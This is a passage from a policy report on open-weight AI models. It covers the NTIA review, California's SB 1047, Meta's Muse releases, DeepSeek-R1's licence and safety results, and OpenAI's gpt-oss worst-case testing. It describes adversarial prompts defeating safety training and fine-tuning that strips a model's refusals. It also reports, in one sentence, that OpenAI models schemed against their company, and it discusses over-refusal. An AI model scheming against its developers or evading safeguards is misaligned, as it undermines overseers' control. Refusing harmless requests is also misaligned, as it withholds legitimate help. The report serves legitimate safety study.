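A week after Zuckerberg's essay, the US government published its own assessment of open weights. President Biden had ordered it in October 2023, and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, invited public comments early in 2024. In March, Mozilla (2024) announced that it had joined the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, in a letter urging the White House and Congress to "exercise great caution" over regulating the publication of open models.

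In *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (30 July 2024), the NTIA advised against restricting open weights for the time being. It found the evidence too weak to show that restrictions were necessary or to rule them out in the future. It proposed that the government collect evidence about risks and benefits, evaluate it against agreed warning signs, and act if the risks became too great, possibly by restricting access to some models' weights.

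The NTIA asked how much risk and benefit open weights add beyond those of closed models and other existing technology, much as Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues had proposed. Supporters of open models got the immediate result they wanted, but on narrower grounds than Zuckerberg's, because the agency did not conclude that open models were safer. It also left room for a later government to restrict them.

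### What California's bill required

Meanwhile California's legislature was debating SB 1047, the bill whose "kill switch" had alarmed members of r/LocalLLaMA. Scott Wiener, a state senator, had introduced it in February 2024. It applied to models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations.

In its final form, the bill required the developer of such a model to protect it against theft, write a safety plan and be able to shut it down. Before release, the developer had to test whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The developer had to take reasonable care to prevent such harm and could not release the model if the risk was unreasonable. From 2026, an independent auditor would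 check compliance every year.

The bill contained its own version of marginal risk. Information from a model did not count towards a critical harm if an ordinary person could reasonably get it elsewhere.

Developers of open models objected to the early text because they could not shut down copies on other people's computers and did not want to answer for everything that strangers might do with a derivative. Wiener accepted amendments on both points. From June, the shutdown requirement covered only copies under the developer's control. Someone who fine-tuned a model heavily enough would become responsible for the result, and from August this applied only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million.

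The August amendments also weakened the bill for every developer. Wiener dropped a proposed state agency and criminal penalties for lying to it. He replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with the more familiar legal standard of reasonable care, and he limited the attorney general's power to sue before harm occurred.

Developers of open models still faced a greater burden. A company that hosts its model can count monitoring and blocking accounts as part of reasonable care, while one that publishes the weights has to show reasonable care before release and account for people who cheaply remove the safeguards. A law about catastrophic misuse could hardly avoid this difference, because it follows from how the two kinds of release work.

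### The argument from openness

Few of the people who feared for their own projects would have had to comply with the bill. Meta reported that training the largest Llama 3.1 model took 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, less than half of the bill's threshold. A hobbyist who removed refusals from that model would have spent far less than $10 million.

The better argument was that if the bill discouraged Meta from publishing its next models, universities and small companies would lose something they could not afford to make. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, made a version of this argument in Fortune in August 2024. She also wrote that programmers would hesitate to build on a model that somebody might switch off. The June amendment had already addressed much of that second objection, because developers no longer had to shut down copies they did not control. Li's start-up had investment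 from Andreessen Horowitz, which campaigned against the bill.

Some opponents said, as forum members had, that safety rules would help incumbents. That claim is hard to reconcile with incumbents' opposition to this bill. *[August 2024] Mozilla encourages Gavin Newsom to veto popular AI regulation bill*, a forum post that criticises Mozilla, lists Google, Amazon, Meta and OpenAI among the companies that asked for a veto. Mozilla also asked for one on 29 August, after the legislature had passed the bill. Closed and open developers wanted the same outcome, though Anthropic, a closed developer, had written that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

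Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He objected that it selected models by cost and size, and might give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller specialised models could be just as dangerous. He also objected that it did not consider whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He did not base the veto on the needs of open developers. His first criticism points towards covering more models, including small ones that are cheap to copy and modify, which is the opposite of what most open-source opponents of the bill wanted. Their lobbying may still have influenced him, but his published reasons do not show it.

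### "Careful about what we choose to open source"

Zuckerberg began to qualify his position in public on 30 July 2025, when he published a letter about "personal superintelligence", meaning AI that exceeds human abilities and helps each person pursue their own goals. In the letter, reproduced in MacDailyNews' *Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg* (2025), he said that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". He added that a free society should empower people as much as possible. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*, took his caution about open source as a sign that Meta might be preparing to publish less.

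Zuckerberg had already expressed some of this caution in an April 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, when he said Meta would stop publishing models if their abilities changed qualitatively and release no longer seemed responsible. But three months later he argued that openness was safer and that Llama had to stay open "generation after generation" to become the standard. In 2025 he cited safety as a reason to keep some models closed, but did not explain why wide access would no longer let defenders keep attackers in check.

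Meta's business position had also changed. Llama was getting a middling reception from users and in independent rankings, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). In 2025 Meta hired Alexandr Wang, the head of the data company Scale AI, in a deal worth $14.3 billion, and offered some engineers pay packages of hundreds of millions of dollars. Open Magazine's *Meta Unveils Muse Spark as Mark Zuckerberg Bets Big on AI Reset* noted that investors wanted a return on such spending.

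### The terms of the Muse models

The new laboratory's first model, Muse Spark, appeared in April 2026 without public weights. Zuckerberg promised that the Muse family would include open models, and Meta released two over the next six months.

| Model | Released | Who can get the weights | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | April 2026 | Nobody outside Meta | Use through Meta's products, with a private preview for selected partners |
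| Muse Glimmer (30 billion parameters) | August 2026 | Anyone | Apache 2.0 |
| Muse Spark Open (816 billion parameters) | October 2026 | People who pass a gate on Hugging Face | Muse Model License, with commercial limits |
| Muse Wonder | October 2026 | Nobody outside Meta | Use on Meta's terms |

Meta released Muse Glimmer under the most permissive terms it had given a major language model. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, welcomed its "clean" licence after the "janky Llama licenses of old". OpenUK had backed Llama 2 despite its restrictions. Saini (2026), in *Meta's Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers*, reported that OpenUK's chief executive, Amanda Brock, called the new terms "a true open source licence without any commercial restrictions" but said the model was not fully open source because Meta had not released its training data and other components.

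Glimmer is also much smaller than the other open model. Meta designed it to run on a laptop and trained it partly to imitate Muse Spark's outputs, a technique called distillation. Developers can do almost anything with Glimmer, but they cannot download Muse Spark. Verdict reported that Meta had assessed Glimmer for open-weight release under the company's own safety framework.

Muse Spark Open came closer to Meta's best work. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) offered "the freedom to run advanced models wherever, including at home". Running it at home takes two of Apple's most powerful desktop computers, with up to 512 gigabytes of memory each. Meta said the licence had "limited commercial terms" under which "many developers" could use the model for free. These terms return to the approach of the Llama licences.

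Meta was more careful about safety than its freedom slogan might suggest. In its *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026), Meta judged the original Muse Spark's remaining catastrophic risks acceptable "for release in Meta AI", its own assistant, partly because the hosted service had safeguards. Those safeguards do not cover downloaded weights, so Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training, tested it against the company's framework for the most severe risks, and reported that it met the thresholds for release. Meta put detailed results in the model card but promised the full evaluation report later, so outsiders could download the weights before they could read all the evidence.

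The six months between the hosted Muse Spark and the open version resemble a staged release. Meta had time to see how people used the hosted model, and its framework implies that a bad test result could have stopped the open one. But Meta both set the thresholds and decided whether the model had met them. Zuckerberg had already announced in August that the weights would follow within weeks, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026).

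### Power as the definition of safety

Zuckerberg published the essay *The Future is for Everyone* on the day Glimmer came out. The balance of power had been one part of his 2024 safety argument, and he now called it "the foundation of safety". He wrote that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even when they were wrong, but if everyone had one, justice would be fairer than it is today. He applied the same reasoning to cybersecurity, arguing that a single superintelligent attacker could break into almost anything, but that universal access to superintelligence would let people secure every system.

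The comparison with a courtroom is of limited help because a hospital and someone attacking its computers have no judge to enforce rules or decide who has the better case. The attacker also needs to find only one unrepaired flaw. Zuckerberg partly addressed this problem by proposing that leading laboratories help the government protect critical systems and show it unfinished versions of new models. He was more hesitant about biological risk, writing that there was little precedent to indicate how likely an attack was.

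Platformer called Zuckerberg's redefinition of safety the most worrying part of the essay. It objected that he treated a monopoly over AI as the danger and neglected the possibility of people losing control of the systems, despite recent reports that OpenAI's models had schemed against the company. Spreading such a model more widely would not make it obey its users. Zuckerberg did name human control over superintelligence as a concern, but he thought it was a mistake to look for a technical way to make one AI serve everybody, because people's values conflict. That is a good argument against letting one company choose an AI's values, but developers would still need to make each person's AI do what that person wants.

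The essay also changed what giving people power meant. In 2024 Zuckerberg wanted developers to hold the weights so that no supplier could restrict them. In 2026 he promised everyone a capable personal agent, with a free version for billions of people and an auction to set the price of extra computing power. Meta can deliver all of this from its own servers. This democratizes use, and many people may benefit, but they depend on Meta much as Meta had complained of depending on Apple.

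In a podcast interview that September, Zuckerberg criticised laboratories for training more advanced models and "not even releasing them", which he called "quite dangerous" (The Next Web, *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is 'quite dangerous'*). The next month Meta kept Muse Wonder's weights private. Wang explained that Meta generally does not open-source its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) contrasted the two positions. The positions are compatible if "releasing" a model means letting people use it, since Meta could offer Wonder as a service. Neither fits easily with the 2024 essay, in which Meta gave away its best Llama model and promised to stay open with each generation.

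Wang's security reason may be sincere, because the models of 2026 could do far more damage than Llama 3.1. But security cannot explain the commercial limits on Muse Spark Open, which do nothing to stop a criminal. Meta's change of business explains them better. Zuckerberg wrote in 2024 that Meta did not make its money by selling access to models. By 2026, as the software company Mixpeek noted, Meta was offering Muse Spark to developers through an API, which let them connect their own software to the model, while keeping the weights behind that service closed. With a product to protect, Meta no longer had the same reason to give away its best model.

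Meta still had reasons to publish other models. Wang expected open models to dominate the industry and wanted their development to stay centred in the United States. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, reported that when Glimmer came out, Zuckerberg criticised American "restrictions" that he said helped "foreign labs". Meta also wanted to win back developers who had built on Llama but were now choosing Chinese models such as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2.

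## DeepSeek-R1: an MIT licence and a national argument

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese company founded in 2023, published the weights of DeepSeek-R1, a model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and programming. It released them under the MIT licence, which has fewer restrictions than Meta's licence for Llama. Six months earlier, Zuckerberg had argued that keeping American models closed would leave the technology with a few big companies and America's adversaries. After R1's release, American supporters of open models soon made competition with China one of their main arguments.

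### What DeepSeek released

R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out its working at length before giving a final answer. The company's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes R1-Zero, an experimental version trained from a base model by reinforcement learning alone. For each problem, the model wrote a group of answers, and a program checked which were correct. Training then made answers that scored above the group's average more likely. On AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, R1-Zero's score rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent.

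R1-Zero's written reasoning was hard to read and mixed several languages. For R1, the team added fine-tuning on readable examples and a final round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpful and harmless answers. R1 scored 79.8 per cent on AIME, against 79.2 for o1, but o1 scored higher on a test of graduate-level science.

With 671 billion parameters, R1 is far too large for an ordinary home computer. DeepSeek also released six smaller models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, which it made by fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama on 800,000 examples prepared with R1's help. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 55.5 per cent on AIME, compared with 9.3 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

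In its announcement, DeepSeek (2025) called R1 "fully open-source" and told developers to "Distill & commercialize freely!" By the stricter definition, R1 is an open-weight model. *DeepSeek R1*, an entry in the European OSAI Index, found no training code and almost no information about the training data. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes only a general description of the data as web pages, e-books and licensed datasets.

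Neither the announcement nor the model card mentions democratizing AI. DeepSeek came closest when it promised "inclusive AGI" in its slogan for an earlier model, V3, according to a thread on the Open Source Initiative's forum, *DeepSeek-R1: does it conform to OSAID?* (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what people can.) The slogan does not specify whether "inclusive" refers to using AI, building it, profiting from it or governing it. In practice, R1 let more people use and build AI, but DeepSeek alone decided what to release and when.

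### What the MIT licence dropped

DeepSeek had released its V2 and V3 models under its own licence, adapted from OpenRAIL, the family of use-restricted licences that grew out of BLOOM's. In the agreement, dated 23 October 2023, DeepSeek promised "both the open and responsible downstream use" of its models (DeepSeek, 2023). It forbade 11 kinds of use, including any military use, exploiting minors, harassment, and spreading false information to harm others.

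| | Earlier DeepSeek licence | MIT licence for R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden uses | 11 | None |
| Derivatives | Must carry the same restrictions | May add their own terms if they keep the original notice |
| Models trained on its output to imitate it | Count as derivatives | No restrictions |
| Misuse | DeepSeek may restrict it remotely | No such right |
| Disputes | Chinese law, in the courts where DeepSeek's Hangzhou company is based | Not specified |

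In a guide to its earlier licence, DeepSeek had already told developers that they could sell products based on its models without paying or registering. They could also distil the models, but the licence's 11 prohibitions applied to the distilled models too. The MIT licence removed those prohibitions, including the ban on military use. DeepSeek also began to let developers train other models on the output of its paid service.

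DeepSeek's stated reason for the change was "clear open access". It did not explain why the earlier licence's concerns about misuse no longer justified any rules. It could reasonably have argued that such rules are almost impossible to enforce, and that crimes committed with a model remain crimes whatever its licence allows. But a ban can still deter companies that take legal advice.

With this decision, use restrictions lost a prominent supporter. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) listed V2 and V3 among the releases that had sped up the adoption of licences with such restrictions. In March, DeepSeek moved an updated V3 to the MIT licence, "just like DeepSeek-R1!" (DeepSeek, 2025). TechNode (2025) noted that the company had not yet published a system card, which usually covers a model's safety tests.

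Mistral and Alibaba had released models under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence before DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence. R1 was unusually capable for a model with such a permissive licence. Four days after its release, it tied for first place with o1 and a Google model in one ranking on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two anonymous answers.

### Liang's reasons

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, had explained his preference for openness in a July 2024 interview, which ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* published in English. "Any moat created by closed source AI will be short-lived," he said in the version quoted by UTS's *What does the man behind DeepSeek want?* Luke Sernau had told his colleagues at Google much the same thing a year earlier.

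Liang said DeepSeek's value lay in its team and what they had learned, so it lost nothing by publishing its code and papers. He said engineers find it rewarding when others follow their work, and called open-sourcing "more of a cultural behaviour than a business one". He also complained that China's technology industry had spent thirty years making money and ignoring innovation (quoted in Fortune, 2025). Liang mainly wanted DeepSeek to contribute original research and be respected for it, and he did not argue in these remarks that the public should control AI.

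Attracting talented staff, sometimes offered as a more practical explanation, fits Liang's own account. If a company's advantage is its people, public recognition helps it recruit and keep them. Attracting users is another plausible motive. Fortune reported that DeepSeek's low prices had started a price war with larger Chinese companies, and free weights could bring in even more developers.

A shortage of processors might also make openness attractive, because other companies can then host the model for customers DeepSeek cannot serve. DeepSeek does not give this reason in its release documents, so it is conjecture.

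DeepSeek risked more than Meta did with Llama, because it opened a paid R1 service on the day it published the weights. The MIT licence allowed any company with enough hardware to offer the same model for less. A business that cared only about income from hosting would have had good reason to keep some restrictions, as Mistral later did with Large 4.

This makes Liang's explanation more credible, though the investment firm High-Flyer Quant also backed DeepSeek, which may not have needed much income. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* analysed leaked minutes from Liang's four-hour meeting with investors in 2026. It judged that he sincerely held an unusual personal vision of technology and cared less than his peers about commercial trends.

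### Safety results after the release

DeepSeek gave R1 some safety tuning. In the last round of training, it rewarded harmless responses, checking the model's reasoning as well as its final answer. However, the first version of the paper compared R1 with other models on about 20 benchmarks, none of which measured safety, and DeepSeek's model card had no section on risks. Mistral had used a system prompt as a substitute for safety tuning, but DeepSeek's card advised against using one because R1 performed better without it.

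Several of the released models did not go through the harmlessness training. DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero only for correct answers in the right format, and it made the six smaller models by fine-tuning without reinforcement learning. The smaller models were also the easiest for ordinary people to run.

A later version of the paper added a long safety report, with outside test results that DeepSeek had collected in April 2025, three months after publishing the weights. DeepSeek acknowledged in the report that sharing a model openly "introduces potential risks of misuse". It also described the control system on its own service. Software checks each user's message against a list of words. If it finds a match, a second model evaluates the conversation to determine whether to withdraw the answer.

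DeepSeek wrote 1,120 test questions, half in Chinese and half in English, and had GPT-4o judge the answers. It then repeated the test with adversarial prompts, which are written to get around a model's safety training. The table gives the share of unsafe answers.

| System | Ordinary wording | Adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|
| R1 alone | 25.2% | 85.9% |
| R1 with DeepSeek's control system | 8.5% | 4.3% |
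| V3 alone | 17.6% | 36.4% |
| V3 with DeepSeek's control system | 5.3% | 2.3% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% |
| o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% |

The figures for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models reflect whatever filters those companies use, so they do not isolate the effect of training. They are still relevant to someone choosing between a closed service and a downloaded copy of R1, because the download does not include DeepSeek's control system. DeepSeek advised developers to build a similar one, but the MIT licence does not require it.

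DeepSeek concluded that open models are more vulnerable to adversarial prompts because people who run them locally have no control system, but that can only be part of the explanation. When both ran without one, V3 gave unsafe answers less than half as often as R1, which came from the same base model. DeepSeek also reported that R1 handled questions about crime "exceptionally well", but this was true only with the control system. Without it, R1 gave unsafe answers to 28.9 per cent of those questions, more than any other model in the comparison.

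With the control system, R1 refused 27.3 per cent of the ordinary test questions, up from 5.6 per cent, and 87.3 per cent of the adversarial ones. DeepSeek did not consider these refusals ideal, because it preferred answers that explained the danger.

R1 did better on outside tests. DeepSeek took four sets of results from HELM, an independent evaluation project at Stanford, in which R1 scored between 95.3 and 97.5 per cent, close to o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. One set was from XSTest, which tests for both harmful answers and false refusals. Its lead author is Paul Röttger, who had criticised Mistral 7B.

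R1 alone did much worse on another public test, HarmBench, which DeepSeek ran itself. It scored 35 per cent, or 58 per cent when the judge did not see its reasoning, so some of the unsafe material appeared only there. DeepSeek attributed the low score mainly to copyright questions, such as requests for song lyrics. Reproducing a song does much less harm than helping with a violent crime, but a single score does not distinguish between them.

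The report was more candid than anything Mistral had published about its first model, and it gave developers good reason to add safeguards. But it came too late to affect the decision to release R1.

### "The wrong side of history"

On 31 January, eleven days after the release, a Reddit user asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about releasing model weights. "I personally think we have been on the wrong side of history here," Altman replied, adding that OpenAI needed a different open source strategy. He said that not everyone at the company agreed and that it was not the highest priority (Willison, 2025).

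When asked about DeepSeek, Sam Altman called R1 "a very good model" and said he expected OpenAI's lead to be smaller than in previous years, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025). This was a notable but vague concession from an incumbent. Altman did not say that OpenAI had been wrong about the risks of publishing weights, or that the public should have more say. Later that year OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, under Apache 2.0.

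There is less evidence that R1 led other competitors to loosen their licences. *Towards fully open models for US research & industry*, The ATOM Project's campaign page for American open models, described NVIDIA's licences as increasingly open in a November 2025 list of American developers, but did not credit DeepSeek. Many other American developers were still releasing smaller models on more restrictive terms. Mistral released its flagship under Apache 2.0 in December 2025, and Meta used the same licence for Muse Glimmer eight months later. The timing of these two releases is consistent with pressure from Chinese models, but R1 was only one of several with permissive terms.

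### A second meaning of "uncensored"

R1's refusals gave some people a different reason to want an altered model. In the first version of its paper, DeepSeek reported that R1 scored 63.7 per cent on a test of factual questions in Chinese, below V3's 68.0, mainly because safety training had taught it to refuse some of them. DeepSeek said R1 could have scored more than 70 without that training. It did not identify the refused questions, and the corresponding passage in the later version omits the explanation.

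The rules for DeepSeek's hosted service suggest that the company understood safety broadly. They cover violence, fraud and self-harm, but also require the reviewing model to enforce "local policies" and to reject answers that glorify "counter-mainstream culture" or teach people to bypass network restrictions. Many people outside China would see some of these rules as limits on speech rather than protection from harm.

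In February 2025 Perplexity, an American AI search company, published R1 1776, a version of R1 altered to remove Chinese political censorship and named after the year of the American Declaration of Independence. Eric Hartford had used "uncensored" to mean that a model seldom refuses anything. Perplexity, by contrast, was objecting to a government's restrictions on political subjects, and a model without those restrictions can still refuse to help someone build a weapon.

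R1's MIT licence allowed Perplexity to make this change. DeepSeek's earlier licence also allowed derivatives, but it banned "inappropriate content subject to applicable regulatory requirements" and applied Chinese law. Anyone publishing an altered V3 that discussed forbidden political subjects might have worried about breaking that licence.

Perplexity's version shows what open weights make possible, since customers of a hosted service cannot retrain the model behind it. It also moved an editorial decision from DeepSeek to Perplexity. The name R1 1776 would probably not have reassured Hartford, who had objected to ChatGPT's American values.

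### Openness as national competition

In August 2025, the ATOM Project (American Truly Open Models) argued that the United States had built its lead in AI on open research and was losing that lead to China. Its signatories included the head of Hugging Face, the venture capitalist Bill Gurley, professors at Stanford and Berkeley, and Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI and worked on the staged release of GPT-2.

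The ATOM Project drew its evidence mainly from Hugging Face. American and Chinese models had each reached about 300 million downloads by August 2025, but the Chinese total was growing faster. Models based on Qwen made up more than 40 per cent of new language models on the site each month, while Llama's share of derivatives had fallen from nearly half in late 2024 to 15 per cent. The project argued that Llama had succeeded "in spite of a restrictive license", and that the simpler terms of Chinese models had removed an obstacle for developers.

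This argument is partly about democratizing development. The ATOM Project held that AI would improve fastest if as many people as possible could help improve the best models, and that open models let people build AI without sending their data to a few closed providers. But it also wanted the United States to concentrate investment in a few laboratories, each with at least 10,000 advanced processors, because many small projects could not train a leading model. More people could then adapt American models, but a few organisations would still decide what to build.

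The ATOM Project also compared cheap Chinese models to "dumping", the sale of subsidised exports below cost to drive out competitors. That comparison is awkward for advocates of open weights, because a free American model could hurt a small developer in France or India in the same way. The objection seems to depend on who gains influence from a widely used model, a benefit the ATOM Project openly called "mindshare" and soft power.

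Andreessen Horowitz, which had campaigned against SB 1047, made the national argument more forcefully. *Open-source AI is ‘China’s game right now’* (Nolan, 2025) quotes Anjney Midha, a partner at the firm, who made the remark in October 2025. Ramaswamy and Perault (2026), in *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, wrote for the firm that 80 per cent of developers building with open source tools were using Chinese ones. They wanted the government to buy open models, fund research on them and give start-ups cheap computing power.

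The ATOM Project's figures support Andreessen Horowitz's view of China's progress, but the firm's preferred policies would also help its own investments. It invests in start-ups, which would benefit directly from cheaper models and public computing power. Ramaswamy and Perault cited an estimate that switching from closed to open models in 2025 would have cut average prices by more than 70 per cent.

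a16z worried about values as well as market share. *Ben Horowitz* (2026), the firm's summary of an interview with its co-founder, warned that values encoded in Chinese weights would shape how devices everywhere treat subjects such as Tiananmen Square. This is not inevitable, since others can retrain the model, as R1 1776 shows. But most people use whatever version is easiest to find, so the developer's choices still matter. A country that distrusts both the Chinese and American governments might reasonably prefer to build its own model.

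In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, with a section on the need to "encourage open-source and open-weight AI". David Sacks, the administration's adviser on AI, said that for the United States to win the AI race, "we have to win in open source too". The ATOM Project welcomed the plan as a turning point in how Americans saw open models. *The State of American AI Policy* (Casado, Midha and Torenberg, 2025), a discussion published by Andreessen Horowitz that August, described a shift from "pause AI" to "win the AI race" and named China's progress as one cause.

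The US government had already decided to tolerate open weights before R1 appeared. The NTIA advised against restrictions in July 2024, and Ramaswamy and Perault noted that the Biden administration also left open weights out of its final export rule on AI. Trump took office on the day R1 was released, and his administration's Action Plan went further by promoting open weights. R1 probably helped the advocates of this active support.

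Ramaswamy and Perault also blamed earlier talk of regulation for discouraging American developers and helping China take the lead. The timing gives this claim limited support. According to the ATOM Project, Llama 3 still outperformed every open Chinese model in July 2024, while California was debating SB 1047, and American developers fell behind after the threat of restrictions had eased. Earlier caution may have affected some developers' later releases, but neither Ramaswamy and Perault nor the ATOM Project showed that any company kept a model closed because of talk of regulation.

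The national argument also changed the debate over marginal risk. Once a capable Chinese model is public, withholding an American one of similar ability prevents little misuse, because criminals can download the Chinese model. This gives the United States a reason to match what is already available, but not to publish something more dangerous. Risk can still build up if the two countries keep matching each other's releases, and the same problem returned in 2026 with Kimi K3.

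## gpt-oss and Inkling: testing for misuse before publishing weights

DeepSeek published R1's weights three months before it collected the outside test results in its safety report. Two American companies later did more safety testing before release. OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, and Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up run by OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati, released Inkling in July 2026. Both companies said they wanted to put AI in more people's hands, and both altered their own models as an attacker might, to find out what the public versions could be made to do.

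### What OpenAI meant by "democratic"

OpenAI released gpt-oss in two sizes. The larger has 117 billion parameters and runs on a single data-centre processor, while the smaller has 21 billion and needs 16 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have.

OpenAI gave its reasons in *Open weights and AI for all* (2025), which promised "democratizing access to AI across industries, communities, and countries globally" and said that AI should not be concentrated in the hands of a few. It made claims about both use and development, saying that individuals, charities and governments could run the models on their own computers and adapt them.

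The same announcement also used "democratic" to describe the country a model comes from. OpenAI hoped that undecided countries would build on "democratic AI and not autocratic AI", and it called AI models a form of soft power. Fortune (2025) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was glad the world would build on American technology "based on democratic values". This use of "democratic" doesn't imply that the public governs the model. OpenAI's argument resembles the ATOM Project's case for American open models, published the same month.

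OpenAI postponed the release twice. In June 2025 Altman attributed the first delay to "something unexpected and quite amazing" rather than to safety, according to Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for 'Something Amazing'*. In July, a week before the new launch date, he said the team needed time for more safety tests and a review of "high-risk areas". "Once weights are out, they can't be pulled back," he wrote in a post quoted by Gizmodo. He gave no new date.

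OpenAI released the models on 5 August, less than four weeks later, under the Apache 2.0 licence with a separate usage policy. It relied on safety tuning, and on tests of what would happen once somebody removed it, whereas BigScience had relied on a licence to discourage misuse of BLOOM in 2022.

### An attack on its own model

Developers of open models had usually estimated harm by counting how often a model refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, pointed out that this tests only the version the developer publishes, which an attacker can modify before using it. The OpenAI team therefore made its own hostile versions of the larger gpt-oss model but did not release them.

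The team imagined an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. The team first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests, which cut refusals to nearly zero while preserving its other abilities. It then trained one version further in biology and another in cybersecurity, and let both search the web.

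OpenAI wanted to know whether either version would reach the level it calls "High" in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI also wanted to know whether gpt-oss would add much to what people could already download. It compared gpt-oss with three Chinese open models, DeepSeek R1-0528 (an update of R1), Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and with its own closed model o3, which it had judged to be below High.

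The four main biology tests covered planning, practical laboratory knowledge and finding mistakes in experimental procedures. The hostile version beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the other three. It was good at answering written questions but worse than human experts at correcting faulty procedures. The hostile version was generally the strongest open model, though on most tests another open model came close to the ordinary gpt-oss. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average across these, the hostile version scored about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek's model with web access.

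Extra training made much less difference in cybersecurity. The team tested the models on contests in which a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text, and on simulated networks that require a longer attack. The hostile version did slightly better on the hardest contests, though the improvement could have been chance, and it stayed behind o3. No model completed an attack on a simulated network without hints. Most failures came from managing time badly, misusing tools or giving up on promising ideas, and had little to do with hacking itself. Developers are already trying to fix those faults, so the result is a poor guide to later models.

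The study probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to the Chinese models than it was, because the team gave those models no hostile training and so underestimated what an attacker could do with them. But Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that their training sets were small and their tools simple, so a determined attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than they did. Most of the tests were also harmless stand-ins for dangerous work, and a good score on written questions does not show that someone could do the work in a laboratory.

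OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase biological risk but would not significantly advance what open models could do. It said this conclusion contributed to its decision to publish the weights.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains that the company at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528. In SecureBio's assessment, the adversarially fine-tuned version of gpt-oss generally beat that model. While OpenAI was still making the comparison, Chinese companies published Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, which were competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss. This made the release of gpt-oss look less consequential, although the model itself was no safer.

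### What the outside reviewers could check

Before the release, OpenAI showed its methods to SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they considered most urgent. For example, it added training on faulty laboratory procedures and a new test based on procedures that are not available online. It declined to run a more elaborate set-up across all its tests because it expected little gain.

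METR (2025), which had made 17 of the recommendations, published its own account in October. It judged that OpenAI had at least partly addressed all six of its urgent recommendations. Its remaining objection was that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for calling a model High. When METR raised this again, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biological and chemical risk, but did not share them or the reasons for them. METR could therefore check how OpenAI measured the model, but could not tell what result would have stopped the release.

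OpenAI had also kept the review narrow. It accepted only recommendations about better measurement of catastrophic risk that it could carry out within 14 working days. It did not ask METR whether it should publish the weights, or what would happen if a biology start-up retrained the model extensively for its own work and then published the result. The second omission is important because OpenAI was offering the weights so that organisations like this could adapt them. A later user might start from a much more capable model than the one OpenAI tested.

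METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. METR said this had not altered its conclusions, but OpenAI did make it remove a reference to differences between the draft and final versions of the study. The review still went further than the checks on earlier open models covered in this report, because OpenAI asked outsiders to criticise an attack on its own model and changed its tests as a result before releasing the weights.

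OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) also announced a $500,000 prize fund for people who found new safety problems after the release. Their findings would mainly help developers of future models.

### Too many refusals, for the wrong people

Users complained that gpt-oss refused too much, as they had about Llama 2-Chat. Meta had measured false refusals in 2023, but OpenAI's model card does not show how often gpt-oss refused harmless requests. The card's safety tables count how often the model avoids an unsafe answer, so a model that refused every request would get a perfect score.

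The worst-case study strengthens the complaint. OpenAI's hypothetical attacker first removes the model's refusals, so the refusals mostly affect people who use the model as published, including would-be attackers who make little effort.

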